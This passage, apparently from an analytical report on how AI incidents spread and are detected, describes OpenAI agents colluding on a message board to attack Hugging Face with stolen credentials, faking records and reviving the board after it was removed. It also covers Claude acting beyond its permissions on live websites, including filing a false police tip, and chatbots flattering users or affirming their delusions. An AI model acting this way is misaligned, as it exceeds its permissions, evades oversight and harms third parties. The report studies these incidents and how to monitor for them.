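More than 50 agents joined the new message board within hours. On 11 July, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but also that they wanted to help their "peers". OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

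The 90% figure covers only agents already using the board, which were probably more willing than average, so it may overstate the chance of passing the fault on. The total of 1,200 is an even poorer guide to R. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so the number of participants would have risen even if the behaviour had become no more contagious. Many agents were also in the same situation, since 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents might have started cheating without reading any messages.

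The attack itself is better evidence of contagion. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them, others built on the discovery, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. Agents working in isolation could not have combined their work like this.

OpenAI had removed the first message board a few days earlier, when it rebuilt the internal service where the agents left messages. That deleted the existing messages but didn't make the agents less likely to write new ones, because the model hadn't changed and still had tasks it couldn't solve. The agents found another way to communicate the day the rebuild finished.

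The attack on Hugging Face faded before OpenAI knew about it. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents had finished their runs, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Limiting how long agents run therefore gives them less time to recruit others, although the messages they leave behind can still influence new agents. Other agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

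Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner than OpenAI did. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that the intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, and that Hugging Face relied heavily on its own AI-based defences to detect it. The intruders obtained some private data and the credentials for many internal systems. IST warns that an organisation with weaker defences could have suffered more damage, and adds that it remained unclear who else was affected.

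OpenAI discovered its role in the intrusion at Hugging Face almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on OpenAI's presentation at a security conference. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI asked whether it had been affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them.

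*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a fault can spread from one organisation's agents to another's when neither organisation can see the whole route. In one attack, Hugging Face could see the intruder but not the message board where the attack was organised. OpenAI had access to the board but wasn't watching it.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to act. Its team saw warning signs in late May, about eight weeks before the alert on 19 July, but the leaders handling the outage in early July did not understand what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Most of the delay therefore came from not recognising the importance of signs the team had already seen.

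OpenAI has since paused some training and tightened its monitoring. It says its current system, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from this incident, so the system may work less well on a different one.

The independent investigation has limits too. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had faked, although all the fakes the investigators found were small tests. The count of messages is probably more reliable than the explanations of why agents sent them.

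### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic has also found its models doing things on the internet that it didn't intend. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that should have required payment or permission, and got around the limits of a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies.

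On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It had been told to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). One page was a police site that asks the public for information, and Claude wrote in the form that it might have some. In a separate case, Claude submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

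Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it, so it went no further. For the reproduction number, this counts as one contact and no transmission. Without the filter, a detective might have spent time on the tip or put it in a case file, where other people and perhaps other AI systems would have read it.

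Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the cases it describes, but the limited impact also depended on luck and on other people's filters. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

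Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In one of those incidents, according to IST, software that Claude had published ran on 15 computers belonging to people with no connection to the test. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

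Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the fourth in August, among transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Unlike the Hugging Face attack, none of these incidents is known to have spread from agent to agent.

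### False statements that return through text

A false statement can spread from one chatbot to another through published text. A chatbot makes a mistake, someone publishes it, and another chatbot finds it in a web search and repeats it as fact.

James Vincent traced an early example for the Verge in *Google and Microsoft's chatbots are already citing one another in a misinformation shitshow* (2023). It began with a joke on the forum Hacker News about Google shutting down its new chatbot, Bard. When a user asked Bard when Google would shut it down, Bard cited the joke and said that Google already had. The user posted the answer on Twitter, and a news article covered the mistake. Microsoft's Bing chatbot then cited the article and told people that Bard had been shut down. Bing soon began giving the right answer.

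Nobody in this chain was trying to deceive anyone, and the news article was accurate. Bing repeated the false statement without the context that showed it was false. Reporting an AI's mistake can therefore help spread it, at least through systems that miss such context. This mistake was easy to correct because anyone could open Bard and see that it still worked. A false claim about a little-known person or a rare disease might last much longer.

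Text can have a high R even if readers rarely repeat it, because one page can have many readers. Suppose people and AI systems read a false page 10,000 times, and one reading in 5,000 leads to a new page with the same claim. R is then 2. If the owner corrects the page after 4,000 readings, R falls to 0.8. The correction doesn't change any copies already made, each of which has its own readers.

A chatbot that searches the web can stop repeating a claim as soon as the source page changes. If the claim has entered a model's training data, it may last until the company retrains the model. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models probably persisted in a similar way, through reused text.

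Some people plant false claims deliberately. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests how often chatbots repeat them. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), it reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

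If we leave out the questions that the chatbots didn't answer, the share of false answers rose less, from about 26% to 35%. The chatbots also corrected false claims more often, in 65% of cases instead of 51%. They had become more willing to answer, which produced more corrections as well as more false answers. These figures are more than a year old and describe models that companies have since replaced.

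NewsGuard's method makes its results hard to apply to ordinary use. NewsGuard tests each false claim with a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone trying to spread it. Two-thirds of the prompts therefore push the chatbot towards the falsehood. Each chatbot gets only 30 prompts per audit, so three bad answers produce a rate of 10%. NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies to help them avoid false claims, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

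In a separate NewsGuard test in March 2025, ten chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. The network is a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put their own questions to four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8% mentioned Pravda sites, often to debunk them. They also criticised NewsGuard for not sharing its questions, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the wording.

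Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots cite these sites mainly when reliable sources have published little on a subject. If they are right, the number of false pages matters less than the lack of good ones. Thousands of copies of a claim about a well-covered war may have little effect, while a single false page about a village no newspaper has written about could be the only source a chatbot finds.

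## Small harms that add up across a population

The attack on Hugging Face began and ended within days. Other AI systems may hurt a tiny share of their users at a roughly steady rate for years. Standing harm is continuing, low-level harm across a population, with no clear start or end. If a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day and one in a million does harm, hardly anyone who tries it will notice a problem, yet it will cause 100 harmful events a day and 36,500 a year.

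### How many people is 0.07%?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often involving fixed false beliefs, and mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood. In a separate count, OpenAI found explicit signs of suicidal planning in the conversations of 0.15% of weekly users.

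OpenAI's page doesn't give a total number of users, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 figure of over 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

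Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The three groups together contain between 1.2 million people, if they overlap as much as possible, and nearly 3 million, if they don't overlap at all. Yearly totals are even less certain. The number of people who show signs of psychosis or mania over a year would be 560,000 if the same people showed them every week, and 29 million if different people did each week.

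OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms from its detection system to find enough of the real cases. Because these signs are so rare, even a very accurate system can get the total badly wrong. Suppose 400,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 80% of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flags three in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 240,000 people. The total is again 560,000, but more than two-fifths of the people flagged are false alarms.

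The table also measures exposure rather than harm. Someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal plans may get a reply that helps, makes things worse, or makes no difference. OpenAI estimates that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut the share of replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65%, both in conversations about psychosis or mania and in those about suicide. When clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on especially difficult conversations, they found smaller reductions of 39% and 52%, respectively. They also disagreed with one another about roughly a quarter of the replies.

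Even a 65% cut would only hold the number of bad replies steady if the number of such conversations nearly tripled.

### Did the chatbot cause it?

The figure of 560,000 people doesn't show how many psychotic episodes ChatGPT caused, because some of its users would have had one that week anyway. If 0.05% of users would have shown signs without the chatbot, ChatGPT accounts for 160,000 of the 560,000. If the share is 0.07%, ChatGPT accounts for none, and if the share is higher, ChatGPT is preventing more episodes than it causes.

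To find out, researchers would have to compare people who use a chatbot with otherwise similar people who don't, ideally by assigning people to the two groups at random. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested effects on people's social lives by randomly assigning some participants to talk to the companion chatbot Replika for three weeks and others to play word games. Such trials work for common outcomes such as loneliness but are much harder to use for rare ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group.

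A more realistic option is to follow a large population for years and record people's chatbot use before any symptoms appear. A single case can't establish whether chatbot use causes the symptoms. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict his doctors, but he also had a drug-induced manic episode.

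The order of events matters because illness can also increase chatbot use. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) cites surveys that link heavier use with poorer mental health, but someone who can't sleep during a manic episode has more time to chat. AI companies could avoid part of this problem by comparing users who happened to receive a new model early with those who received it later. That would show whether one model is worse than another, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

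The best clinical evidence so far comes from Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. In 28 cases (0.013%), the notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. The chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, and it seemed to set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. In another six, the AI became the focus of the delusion.

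Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a larger share than among patients with psychosis who used AI harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in the illness may be especially vulnerable. But all the patients compared had AI mentioned in their notes, so the comparison can't show how often people who don't use chatbots become ill.

Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%. This is hard to accept because their figure covers more than three years and counts patients whose psychosis got worse through chatbot use, while OpenAI's covers one week and counts users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. Their figure is also probably too low, because a case could be counted only if a clinician learned about the chatbot use and wrote it down. They note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release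 of GPT-4o in May 2024. That is more than chance would suggest, since only a little over half of the study period came after the release, but chatbot use was growing and clinicians may have become more likely to ask about it. They call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs.

Self-reported cases of harm look somewhat different. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports, of which 45% involved a suspected new mental illness and only 32% mentioned an earlier one. Delusions were present in 102 reports, and the chatbot had validated the belief in about half of those. The people reporting chose to come forward, and there was no comparison group.

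Researchers can test the chatbot's side of the conversation more directly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots in such conversations were highly sycophantic and told users how important they were. *DelusionEval* (2026) gives different models the same 677 conversation histories and checks whether each model's reply shows behaviour linked to delusional spirals. Because the histories are the same, any difference in the replies must come from the models or from chance. The test can't measure how the replies would affect a real person.

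*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, correctly concludes that the evidence cannot prove that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. But the clinical cases and the chat logs both suggest that chatbots make existing delusions worse. There is much less evidence that they make healthy people psychotic. Companies don't need to settle that question before they stop their models from agreeing with delusions.

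### When users like the answers that mislead them

Chatbots can also mislead people who are not ill. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a scale from none to severe.

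| What the rating model found | Share of conversations | Per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 300,000 |

In the worst conversations, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" to tell users that strangers or government agencies were persecuting them. Users usually raised the suspicion themselves, Claude agreed, and they built on its agreement. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

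The risk varies widely by topic, but if it were the same 0.076% for every conversation, about a third of people who talk to Claude ten times a week would have a conversation of the first kind within a year. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. Someone who asks Claude about their marriage every night may therefore have many such conversations, and a programmer may have none. Sharma and colleagues couldn't count how many each person had, because they analysed each conversation in isolation.

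Harm can build up within one person as well as across a population. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes an assistant that validates the same account of events in session after session, learns which explanations the user accepts, and tailors its reassurance to them. Each reply might pass a safety check on its own. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* makes the same point about a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of talking to a companion chatbot.

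Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief were also more satisfied than average, but those who had acted against their values were less satisfied. Complaints alerted OpenAI and Anthropic to the faults in GPT-4o and Claude Code, but people who are pleased with a false belief are unlikely to complain about it, so the harm could go undetected for a very long time.

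Ratings are also a risky guide for training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program used in training chatbots that predicts which answers people will prefer. Choosing the answers it scored highest on 360 invented prompts barely changed how common disempowering replies were. This suggests that ordinary training may not make the problem worse but won't remove it.

The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more open about their problems. Better models may also have made fewer ordinary mistakes for people to rate, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

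The classification is also rough. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. Mistaking a few moderate cases for severe ones could considerably change a figure as small as 0.076%. The results cover only Claude, so the 76,000 severe cases a day that Sharma and colleagues calculate for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations is only an illustration.

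### The Grok images of January 2026

Many people's separate actions can also add up quickly. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. Users could ask it to alter photographs, and it would post the results publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

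In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, New York Times journalists Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They estimate that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, put the total at about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children over 11 days. According to The Decoder, its random sample of 20,000 images included 12,995 that were sexualised, of which 101 probably showed children. This gives the widely reported estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children. Because that estimate is based on only 101 examples, the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000 due to sampling error alone.

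Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives another common figure, 6,700 images an hour. This is the average from a 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh on 5–6 January, though it is sometimes mistaken for a momentary peak. The other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour combined, according to TechSpot. The later estimates from the Times and the Center imply higher averages for Grok, about 8,300 and 11,400 an hour respectively. Oh may have used a narrower definition or counted on a quieter day.

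The requests probably spread partly by imitation, without anyone needing to organise them, because each public image showed other users what they could ask for. But Musk's post reached a huge audience at once, and some people would have tried the feature without seeing anyone else's results. Attributing the whole fourteenfold increase to imitation would therefore overstate the reproduction number.

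The people in the photographs had often not asked Grok for anything. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes a similar case from 2023, in which students at a Spanish secondary school used an app to make nude images of their classmates. Those images circulated in the students' messaging groups. On X, Grok both made the images and published them to a large audience.

X restricted the feature to some paying users on 8 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that X announced a wider restriction on 14 January, saying that nobody could use Grok's account to create images of real people in revealing clothing. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations, and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that some governments threatened to suspend X and Grok. The Times estimates that before the first restriction Grok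 was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so acting one day sooner would have spared many people.

After the restrictions, Grok's account on X mostly stopped producing bikini pictures but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private. Conger and colleagues could count the images on X because they were public. If the same users moved to the app, the harm would be harder to measure and could continue for years, which would make it a standing harm.

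### Could many small harms become a catastrophe?

Some philosophers argue that accumulated harms could eventually threaten civilisation. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this with the more familiar fear of a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

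Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI has filled public debate with fakes, put many people out of work, and made surveillance and cyberattacks routine. Then an AI-driven attack cuts off power on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and governments can't organise a joint response because there is so little trust left. Society might have survived the same blackout if the earlier harms hadn't weakened it.

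Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will make one another much worse, and the combined result could be a catastrophe. The second claim does most of the work, because without it many small harms might remain just that. Bales supports it with four ways in which harm could weaken society's response to further harm:

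- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments.
- Dealing with one crisis could use up the people and money needed for the next, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and see little reason to fix it.
- Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong.

Bales doesn't claim that a catastrophe is likely, only that it is plausible enough to investigate.

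The obvious objection is that societies learn between incidents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and institutions to manage their hazards. Bales also concedes in a footnote that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harm.

The disagreement depends on how much society recovers between incidents and how much it learns from each one. Suppose society starts with 100 units of capacity to cope, each incident uses up 10, and society regains 8 before the next one. Capacity runs out at the 46th incident. If incidents come twice as often, so society regains only 4 each time, capacity runs out at the 16th. But if society regains 8 each time and people learn enough from each incident to make the next one 5% less damaging, capacity never falls below 86, and from the sixth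 incident onwards society regains more than it loses. This small amount of learning is enough to prevent the collapse, provided it happens after every incident.

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the 2008 financial crisis to explain why small failures might not lead to stricter rules. Over many years before the crisis, banks reduced the cash they kept in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures did little damage and prompted no stricter rules. The system looked sound until it was close to breaking. Caution may not help either, because releasing each additional AI system adds very little risk, even if the total becomes large.

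Vredenburgh was responding to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think that a serious accident could help win support for a ban on dangerous AI. They reply that their argument can include slow risks because it extends far into the future. But a longer time horizon doesn't make it easier to notice that a system is weakening.

The recent cases support both sides to some extent. X restricted Grok within two weeks, OpenAI retrained its model, and the US Congress held five hearings in 2025 that covered chatbots and mental health, according to *DelusionEval*. Each response followed visible harm. Society has had much less chance to learn from misleading conversations that users enjoyed, or from images made in private.

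None of this shows that the harms are weakening society's ability to deal with later harms, which Kasirzadeh's and Bales's arguments both depend on. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that such effects are too complex to predict by saying that this is a reason to monitor them. Monitoring is reasonable, but the answer doesn't establish that anyone could recognise the critical threshold in time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make societies more resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Some researchers propose monitoring standing harm against a baseline. Vredenburgh points to the stress tests that central banks adopted after 2008, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. She says researchers still need to develop comparable ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI.

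## Signals that an incident is growing

Rising reports, or reports from new places or new groups of people, show that harm from an AI incident is already spreading. Other signals show that a fault could spread, even if it has hurt hardly anyone so far. The fault may be in a shared component or in software that updates automatically, or it may be able to copy itself. The system may also lack a working fallback or take a long time to reverse.

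Investigators can learn little from ten complaints unless they also know how many companies use the faulty system and how quickly it can be switched off or rolled back. If the fault is in one shop's chatbot, which staff can switch off in a minute, ten complaints may reflect most of the harm it will ever cause. The same ten may be the first of thousands if the fault is in a model that forty companies use and that takes a day to roll back.

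No organisation can see all of these signals. The table is a rough guide to who can see what.

| Signal | What it shows | Developer | Company using the model | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising reports | Harm is spreading | For its own products | For its own customers | If people post publicly |
| New places or groups | Harm is spreading | If it knows who its users are | Usually | If people say who they are |
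| Shared component | Harm could spread | Partly, from its customer list | Only its own supplier | Rarely |
| Automatic distribution | Harm could spread | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Ability to copy itself | Harm could spread | If it monitors its agents | Within its own systems | Rarely |
| No working fallback | Harm could spread | Rarely | Yes | Usually after it fails |
| Slow reversal | Harm could spread | Yes | For its own product | Rarely |

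*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares the organisations that could collect reports of harm. A developer knows when it changed the system and can fix it, but may choose to ignore what the reports show. A hospital that uses AI to write up appointments can't repair the software, but it can warn the maker and advise its doctors. A government or charity can apply pressure from outside, but it knows almost nothing beyond what people report.

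Politis' *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Hit by Widespread Disruptions* describes problem reports rising sharply at about the same time for several chatbots and the programming tool Cursor. Downdetector showed the rise publicly, but not whether the services shared a failed component.

### A simple threshold

Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, analysed 3.72 million American problem reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026 about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, and the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports.

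The four AI services had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) presents the increase as a decline in reliability, but some of it may have happened only because the number of users grew. There were almost no reports about Claude for about the first 196 of the 471 days, until mid-July 2025. If all those days had fewer reports than any later day, Claude's median for the whole period falls among the quietest 15% of days since mid-July. If Claude's user base has grown tenfold since then, an ordinary day would now be close to the threshold, even if each person had no more trouble than before.

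Ookla's rule identifies days that are unusual for a service, which may not be the days when the most people have trouble. ChatGPT had four of the five highest daily report counts among AI services, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025, but it rarely exceeds the rule's threshold of ten times the median because its usual count is high. The rule would also miss a fault that doubled complaints for months.

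### How fast reports are growing

The doubling time is the number of days it takes for reports to double at their current rate of growth:

doubling time = days elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(later count ÷ earlier count)

If daily reports rise from 20 to 80 in six days, they have doubled twice, so the doubling time is three days. At that rate, a company that needs six days to stop a fault should expect four times as many reports a day by the time it succeeds.

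An estimate of an incident's doubling time can be badly wrong if it includes unrelated complaints. Suppose a company always gets about 100 complaints a day, and a new fault adds 5 on Monday, 10 on Tuesday, 20 on Wednesday and 40 on Thursday. Complaints about the fault are doubling every day, but the total rises only from 105 to 140, which suggests a doubling time of about a week.

Subtracting the usual 100 solves the problem only once the excess is large enough to see. A daily count of 100 can easily vary by 10 in either direction by chance, so the company would probably notice nothing on Monday or Tuesday.

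### Which complaints have become more common

Drug regulators face the same difficulty as Ookla, because a popular medicine gets more reports than a rare one even if it is no more dangerous. They often use the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares shares of reports instead of numbers. Applied to a change in an AI product, it is

PRR = share of complaints about a problem after the change ÷ share of complaints about it elsewhere

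Suppose wrong drug doses account for 30 of 1,000 complaints after a change and 60 of 10,000 complaints about other versions and products. The shares are 3% and 0.6%, a ratio of 5. If the number of users doubles and every kind of complaint doubles with it, the ratio stays at 5.

The ratio can mislead in other ways. If an outage adds 1,000 complaints about failed logins after the change, the share of complaints about wrong doses falls to 1.5% and the ratio falls to 2.5, although just as many people are getting wrong doses. If the comparison products use the same faulty model, they will have the same problem, and the ratio may be close to 1.

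The ratio is also imprecise when there are few reports. In the example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2 to 7.7. With a tenth of the data (3 complaints out of 100 against 6 out of 1,000), the ratio is still 5, but the interval runs from 1.3 to about 20. Regulators therefore set minimum conditions. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and evidence that the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

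The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested how much time such a rule saves by applying one to old reports. The rule required three cases and a confidence interval entirely above 1. Of 405 important side effects that regulators and companies had recognised between 2003 and 2007, it would have flagged 217 (54%) before the usual methods did, by an average of 2.45 years. It flagged 79 later and never flagged the other 109 during the study. Staff would have had to assess about seven signals for each one that gave an early warning.

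That is a good result for medicines, which can stay on sale for decades. An AI company may replace its model several times in 2.45 years, so it needs a method that works on days or weeks of data.

### Small excesses that persist

A fault that raises complaints from 100 a day to 110 is hard to see on any single day. A cumulative-sum test adds up the excess from day to day:

today's sum = yesterday's sum + today's count − normal count − allowance

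If the result is negative, the sum returns to zero. The allowance keeps small excesses from adding up. An alarm sounds when the sum passes a chosen limit.

Suppose the normal count is 100 complaints a day, the allowance is 5 and the limit is 30. If the company gets 108, 112, 107, 115, 111 and 109 complaints on six successive days, the running sum goes 3, 10, 12, 22, 28, 32, and the alarm sounds on the sixth day, even though none of the counts would have looked alarming alone.

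Setting the limit lower gives earlier warning but more false alarms. The table gives averages for daily counts that follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Alarm rule | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a lasting rise to 110 |
|---|---|---|
| One day above 130 | 741 | 44 |
| Sum above 30 | 118 | 6 |
| Sum above 40 | 336 | 8 |
| Sum above 50 | 930 | 10 |

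A cumulative-sum test with a limit of 50 beats the single-day rule in both columns. The single-day rule is still useful for sudden failures, because it would usually catch a jump to 140 on the first day.

A limit of 30 detects the fault four days sooner than a limit of 50 but produces eight times as many false alarms. For a company that tracks one kind of complaint, the lower limit gives one false alarm every four months, which is tolerable. A company that tracks 50 kinds separately would get about three a week, compared with one every 19 days at the higher limit.

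The choice of limit matters less for a fault that spreads quickly. If the fault causes one extra complaint on the first day and the number doubles daily, then, ignoring chance variation, the sum passes 30 on the sixth day and 50 on the seventh. The higher limit delays detection by only one day, though the harm roughly doubles in that time.

### Finding the group that is harmed

A fault may harm one group of people while hardly changing the total number of complaints. Someone who is refused a loan can't tell whether the refusal was bad luck or part of a pattern. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) proposes a way to find such patterns as reports arrive. The method raises an alarm when a group's share of the reports is more than a chosen multiple of its share of the system's users.

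Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable for constant checking because they assume someone looks at the data only once. A company that runs a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm on fresh data every day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. Dai and colleagues use tests that allow for constant checking.

One of these tests works like a series of bets. Suppose young men are 5% of the people who receive a vaccine, and researchers want an alarm if young men make up more than 10% of the reports of a side effect. In a simple version of the test, the researchers start with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiply it by 1.9 whenever a report concerns a young man and by 0.9 whenever it doesn't. If exactly 10% of reports concern young men, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. If the true figure is 40%, the stake typically grows by about a fifth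 with each report.

A large stake is therefore evidence that the group makes up too many of the reports. For 29 groups and a 10% chance of any false alarm, the alarm sounds when a group's stake reaches 29 ÷ 0.1 = 290, which takes about 30 reports in this example. The full method also adjusts the size of the bets based on earlier reports.

Dai and colleagues tried the betting test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination. Set to flag groups with more than twice their expected share of reports, the test would have identified men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Raising the multiple from two to three would have delayed the first alarm by 13 days. A quicker test would have raised the first alarm on 22 February, after 34 reports, but its protection against false alarms is only approximate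 with so few reports.

These dates hold only if somebody already knew to look for myocarditis. That is a reasonable assumption, because doctors had begun to describe individual cases in early 2021, but an AI company may not know which of many possible harms to test for.

A second trial used 2019 data on mortgage applications to three large American lenders. The aim was to find groups whose members were often refused despite having manageable debts. Nobody had collected complaints from the applicants, so the researchers simulated them. When applicants with healthier finances were more likely to complain, the betting test gave these results on average:

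| Alarm when a group's share of reports exceeds its expected share by | Reports needed | Group's true risk, compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 638 | 1.70 times |
| 1.4 times | 1,542 | 1.77 times |
| 1.6 times | 4,157 | 1.82 times |
| 1.8 times | 16,425 | 1.98 times |

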